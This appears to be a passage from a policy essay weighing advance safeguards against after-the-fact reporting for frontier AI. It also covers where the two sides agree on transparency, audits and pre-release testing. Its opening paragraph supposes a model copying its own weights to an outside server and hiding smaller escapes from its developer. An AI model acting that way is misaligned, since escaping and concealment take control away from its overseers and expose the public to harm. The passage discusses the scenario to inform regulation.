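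A model could copy its weights to a server outside the company. Smaller escapes may come first, but the model may have learned to hide them. The developer cannot switch off the copy, so acting late can do many times more harm than a mistaken safeguard. Better reporting might help officials find the copy, but it would not undo the escape.

A new pathogen is a harder case for the argument, because the first successful attack could itself be catastrophic. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can guard those steps without controlling AI. This is their strongest point on biology, and it fits the laboratory trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help. But those protections work only if governments build them before an attack, so they are also advance safeguards, applied to laboratories and suppliers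 instead of AI companies.

Hacking is an intermediate case. Attackers can act faster than anyone can report, and data theft can't be undone, but defenders can repair most systems and usually see weaker attacks first. Reports are useful, but they aren't enough for models that can already break into well-defended networks.

### Where the two sides agree

Few of the people quoted here think current laws are enough. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter", and they want California to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Bailey calls transparency a starting point. Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that make companies invest in controlling their agents, and standards for how those companies govern themselves. They call these standards a key way to pace the frontier, borrowing Amodei's phrase.

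Both camps also accept disclosure as a minimum. CSIS found that the state and international rules it compared share transparency, published safety frameworks and risk assessment. Kapoor and Narayanan say people agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research whether or not they think AI is a normal technology. They add that the federal government has not acted on any of these.

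Audits have some unexpected supporters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors need extensive access to non-public information and should examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. Singh (2026) writes in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that Ball's job at OpenAI includes shaping the company's policy on frontier AI, though this does not prove that his own views have changed.

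Even some sceptics are open to checks before release. The newsletter writer Ben Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and would normally rely on existing law. But in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he finds it practical in principle to make companies evaluate an internal model before they use it to build the next one. He also asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model had met them.

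Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest how a government could prepare before answering those questions. It would avoid overregulation in the short term while building its ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This fits the evidence better than either waiting or writing every threshold now, provided the government actually builds that ability.

The federal government has so far built little capacity to test models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory testing before release, says observers across the political spectrum agree that the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has too few staff and too little money. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require the center to evaluate each frontier model before release but let developers release the model if the center missed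 a deadline.
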